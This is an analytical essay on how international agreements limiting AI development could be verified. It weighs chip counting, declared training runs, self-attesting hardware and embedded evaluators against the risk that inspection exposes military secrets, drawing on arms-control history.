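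Under a deal, the inspector can offer the builder a payoff of up to 4 and still do at least as well as in a war. Since a payoff next year counts 0.9 times as much as one this year, continued compliance is worth 3.6 to the builder. A secret attempt is worth 4.04 if the inspector cannot detect it and 2.60 if detection is certain. The builder therefore complies if inspections have at least a 31 percent chance of exposing an attempt before it succeeds.

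Suppose inspections also reveal where the builder's other forces are weak, which improves the inspector's prospects in a war at the builder's expense. The builder can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 2.6 to it. The prize from next year on is worth 9 today, so at most 6.4 is left for the inspector, or about 7.1 in next year's terms. If inspections make a war worth more than 7.1 to the inspector, no division of the prize satisfies both countries.

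| What the inspector gains in a war from each 10 points of detection | Lowest detection chance that deters cheating | Highest detection chance that is safe to allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 37% |

In the first row, inspectors learn only whether a country is complying, so a deal is always possible. Coe and Vaynman show that this holds however tempting cheating is, and that detection never has to be perfect. In the last row, any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating reveals too much, so the countries fight although both would prefer a deal.

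They find the pattern in several arms negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain refused inspections that would have shown how low its military stocks were. In the 1980s, American officials proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised they could not accept the same treatment themselves. The 1987 treaty became possible after they devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile at a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones.

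### Where AI falls among earlier technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, asked which technologies make this trade-off worst. They compared technologies on two qualities: distinguishability, here between military and civilian uses rather than between attack and defence, and integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and doing so exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. The study covered 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and counted 29 cases because some of the technologies changed over time.

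| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since about 1970. The technology itself put few obstacles in the way of limits. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often agreed limits, but relied on their own intelligence or tightly restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some limits worked, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. States agreed almost no limits. The exception, the ban on biological weapons, has no standing system for checking compliance. |

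Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the bottom right, which they call the dead zone. This is a forecast, since AI is not one of their 24 technologies. They also left out computer chips and supercomputers because these are neither weapons nor weapons platforms. Both would score badly on the two qualities, but states have had little reason to limit them, so including them would have made the nature of a technology seem to matter more than it does.

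Katzke and Futerman accept this forecast for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to recognise because it would need the largest data centres, and that no economy would yet depend on it. This argument was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now. The leading companies train their strongest models to sell them, so a huge data centre may be a step towards superintelligence, an ordinary business investment, or both.

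A limit on all training above a certain size would not require inspectors to determine what the training was for. But it would also restrict commercial work, which earlier arms treaties mostly left alone.

### What the main proposals would show

| Proposal | What it shows | When | What it leaves unknown | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Who has the means to train a large model | Before training | What the chips are doing | In use, with large gaps |
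| Declaring training runs | The size and timing of a run | Before and during training | What the model can do | Some reporting, without independent checks |
| Chips that attest to their own use | How much computing took place, and perhaps what kind | During training | What the model can do, and anything run on other chips | Mostly research |
| Evaluators inside companies | What unreleased models can do, and how the company handles them | Before release | Projects the evaluators never see | Voluntary and partial |

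**Counting chips.** Outsiders can identify who owns most AI chips but not where most of them are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounted for 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could identify many of the remaining owners but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

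Satellites can usually find a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts. One classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a site several times larger, though they think 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal.

Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals they compare would ban training above a fixed amount of computing, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If each of its 10,000 chips sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the site would take about eight years to reach the highest limit, a month to reach 10^25 and three days to reach 10^24. Satellites are therefore much better suited to enforcing a loose limit than a strict one. As developers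 learn to train good models with less computing, a treaty would need stricter limits to prevent the same capabilities, which would make detection harder.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. An inspectorate could track each new chip from the factory, but it would still have to find the millions already sold.

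**Declared training runs.** *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size before it began. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for access if the two did not match. Neither country would have to stop any training run, but each would know in advance that its rival was about to train a large model. The size of a run is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

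Governments already ask for some of this information. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' reports, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against a party trying to mislead them. Even at 95 percent accuracy, most alarms could be false. If one large computing job in 100 were an undeclared training run, and the software missed 5 percent of those runs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other jobs, only about 16 percent of its alarms would be real. Each false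 alarm could lead to a demand to inspect an innocent site.

**Chips that record their own use.** A chip could keep a signed record of its work, giving inspectors evidence during training without showing them the model. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations and a protected area that can confirm what software it runs. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the H100's protection doesn't cover work split across many chips, such as frontier training.

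Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chips with tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Amodei fears a disaster within 6 to 12 months, before these chips could be developed. A simpler tool that is closer to use is software that could check roughly where a chip is by timing how long it takes to respond to a signal. Setup and several years' maintenance would cost an estimated total of less than $1 million.

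The two sides would also have to trust whoever made the meter. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, so Beijing is unlikely to accept records produced by an American chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a research method for recording what enters and leaves a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides must trust. The method produces raw evidence of how the chips are used, but inspectors would still need other methods to determine whether that use was allowed.

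Placing evaluators inside companies is the only proposal that would give outsiders direct evidence of what an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2 can do. Evaluators could also see whether a company was keeping its safety promises. Britain's AI Security Institute already does some of this by testing models before release, with their developers' agreement. Ansari considers physical inspection of data centres feasible now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Audits that could catch someone determined to deceive inspectors are further off. The most demanding standard Ansari describes includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring, and the researchers who proposed it say it is not yet feasible.

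Evaluators would also learn the most secrets. That risk is manageable between American companies, because a court can punish an evaluator who leaks, but it is much harder to manage between countries. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and free of spies. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations teams that inspected Iraq in the 1990s. An evaluator that Anthropic and OpenAI both trust might not reassure the Chinese government at all.

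### How better monitoring can shrink the room for agreement

It is tempting to conclude that governments only need better instruments. Daley argues that better instruments can make agreement harder, through a loop that runs as follows:

1. Analysts with better AI can infer more from the same records. A log meant to show only the size of training runs might also reveal how often a laboratory experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips.
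2. The country under inspection expects this and hands over less.
3. Its rival is then less sure that it is complying.
4. Opponents of the deal in the rival's own government say that the remaining doubt is unacceptable, and demand more access.
5. More access increases the fear of spying, and the loop starts again.

The fourth step is political, as the nuclear test ban talks of 1963 show. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, and a ban on those would have required inspectors.

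Daley's loop is an argument that can't be tested, because no AI treaty exists. In the worked case above, better analysis would leave no acceptable level of inspection if it raised the inspector's gain from 0.2 to 0.3 for each 10 points of detection. But some technology improves detection more than it increases exposure. Satellites let the superpowers limit long-range missiles in the 1970s without sending inspectors, and the factory sensor of the 1980s was designed to reveal as little as possible. The danger seems greatest for general-purpose records that analysts can store, combine with other data and re-examine with newer models.

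For this reason Daley wants monitoring systems that separate proof of compliance from other information and let the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but have not shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Daley also wants experts from both countries to test the tools together before negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this with tools for monitoring nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

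All of this assumes that both countries want a warning. The leading country would have little reason to give one if it expected a decisive and lasting advantage.

### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

If AI is in the dead zone, another option is to try to move part of it out. In their chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel. Its members would agree to make military AI recognisable to outsiders, for example by giving it a cryptographic watermark, special hardware or its own isolated networks. They would audit one another and sell military AI only to countries that adopted the same rules. The cartel would not limit how capable AI becomes.

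The history of rockets suggests that governments can make a technology easier to recognise. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Both superpowers then moved their missiles into underground silos, which made them easy to distinguish from space rockets when seen from above. But they did this to protect the missiles from attack, whereas an army would adopt a watermark mainly to inform its rivals.

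Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and could buy only from members, and firms would usually rather help write the rules than be shut out of a market. The American chemical industry could have lost up to $600 million a year if it had stayed outside the treaty banning chemical weapons.

A watermark proves that a system is military, but the plan's weakness is that systems without one may also be military, since armies can use ordinary commercial models.

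Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel also works only if any secret lead is short, cheating brings only a limited advantage, and the first country to reach AGI does not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. These conditions may hold for targeting software or drones, but they exclude the case that worries Hendrycks and Khoja, in which a small lead becomes decisive.

### Capability, behaviour or intention

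Most of these tools would show how developers behave. Declarations and attesting chips record what a developer did with its computers. Counting chips measures resources, which are one part of capability. Evaluators could measure the capability of any model they were allowed to test. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that rules for a technology like AI should cover behaviour, such as how states use it, because outsiders can observe the effects. But outsiders may learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

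None of the tools would reveal intentions, and a refusal to accept inspection is poor evidence of them. Before the 2003 war, American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. It had none, and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction largely to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Yet he did plan to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. A perfect inspection in 2002 would have shown that Iraq had no such weapons but would not have revealed this plan.

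Coe and Vaynman say that good enough monitoring, such as permanent inspections, makes trust unnecessary, because a hostile state that expects its rival to detect cheating immediately has no reason to cheat in secret. It could still expel the inspectors and race openly. Suppose a country could train a model that gave it a decisive advantage three months after doing so, and its rival would need six months to catch up. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the rival has lost nothing, since it would have faced the same race without a deal, but this holds only if it kept its own chips and researchers ready while the deal lasted. If it had let them go because it trusted the inspections, it would be worse off than if it had never signed.
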